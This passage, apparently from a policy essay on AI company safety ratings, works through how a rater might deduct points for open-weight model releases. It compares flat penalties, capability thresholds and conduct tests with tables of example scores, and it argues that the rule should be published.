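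An industry letter published in August (Microsoft, 2026) argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It supports open models partly because they allow "protections tied to real and demonstrated" risk. The first point counts against a flat penalty. Protections based on demonstrated risk are compatible with a capability threshold, so a rater can accept much of the letter and still take points from C.

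If the rater deducts nothing, A and C tie at 40 even though only C published a capable model without knowing what it could do. A label saying that the weights are public wouldn't separate them, because both companies' weights are. The label would also have to show the model's measured abilities and whether the developer had tested them, and readers who sort by total score might never look at it.

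The incentives favor neither releasing nor withholding weights. This protects harmless releases, but it also means company C gains nothing by withholding a model that later proves dangerous.

### The size of the deduction

The next table shows how many points each company could gain by changing its behaviour if the deduction is 15. It assumes that testing would raise C's base score to 60, that the results would be reassuring, and that the rules apply only to open releases.

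| Rule | A withholds its weights | B withholds its weights | C withholds its weights | C tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Capability threshold | 0 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Conduct test | 15 | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| Combined | 0 | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| No deduction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The combined rule gives only C a reason to withhold its weights, and it gives C a stronger reason to test. If closed developers faced the same conduct test, C would no longer gain by withholding an untested model. That is the right result for a score that measures care, but a designer who measures risk might still want to reward C for keeping control of the model.

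Changing the size of the deduction affects some rankings more than others. Each cell below gives the scores of A, B and C in that order.

| Rule | 5 points | 15 points | 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | 35, 55, 35 | 25, 45, 25 | 15, 35, 15 |
| Capability threshold | 40, 55, 35 | 40, 45, 25 | 40, 35, 15 |
| Conduct test | 35, 60, 35 | 25, 60, 25 | 15, 60, 15 |
| Combined | 40, 60, 35 | 40, 60, 25 | 40, 60, 15 |
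| No deduction | 40, 60, 40 | 40, 60, 40 | 40, 60, 40 |

With a capability threshold, B ties with A when the deduction is 20 points and scores lower when it is larger, so a company that tested a strong model can rank below one that didn't test a weak model. That order would be strange in a rating of how carefully companies behave, though someone who cares only about the danger from each model may accept it. Under a flat penalty, B scores lower than the closed company D once the deduction exceeds 10 points. With the conduct test or the combined rule, the order of A, B and C stays the same for any deduction, so choosing the wrong size matters less.

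The combined rule protects innocent companies better than either rule alone, but it lets more companies like C escape the deduction. Suppose the rater wrongly classes 20% of dangerous models as weak and wrongly passes 20% of careless developers, and the two errors are independent. C loses its points only if the rater gets both judgements right, which happens 64% of the time, so it escapes in 36% of cases, compared with 20% under either rule alone. If the rater also wrongly flags 20% of weak models and 20% of careful developers, a careful company with a weak model loses points in only 4% of cases.

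B's full 60 points may also be too generous for a score that measures risk, since a developer can't withdraw released weights, however carefully it tested the model. A designer could take 5 points from any open model above the threshold and another 10 if its developer failed the conduct test. A, B and C would then score 40, 55 and 25, so B would lose some points for the remaining danger, but far fewer than C.

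### What the designer should publish

Companies can't read the rule used in the US review because it is secret. Theresa Payton, who was White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify its benchmarks, but saw none for hiding how the programme worked. A rater can likewise keep its test questions private and publish its rule.

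The published rule should state which releases it covers, where the threshold is, whose tests count, and what happens if results are missing. It should also state the exact deduction and how long it lasts. A developer could then work out its likely score before deciding whether to release a model, so the score could influence the decision.

The designer should state beside the rule whether the deduction is for carelessness or for the risk that the model creates, so that companies and readers can challenge the reason. B can object to a deduction for carelessness by pointing to its thorough testing, but to challenge a deduction for risk, it would have to show that the model adds little danger.

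Finally, the designer should publish every company's score with and without the deduction. With a 15-point deduction above a capability threshold, the entries would look like this:

| Company | Without the deduction | With the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 25 |
| D (closed) | 50 | 50 |

B ranks first in one column and D ranks first in the other. A hospital that plans to run B's model behind its own controls can use the first column, while an official worried about what strangers will do with the weights can use the second.
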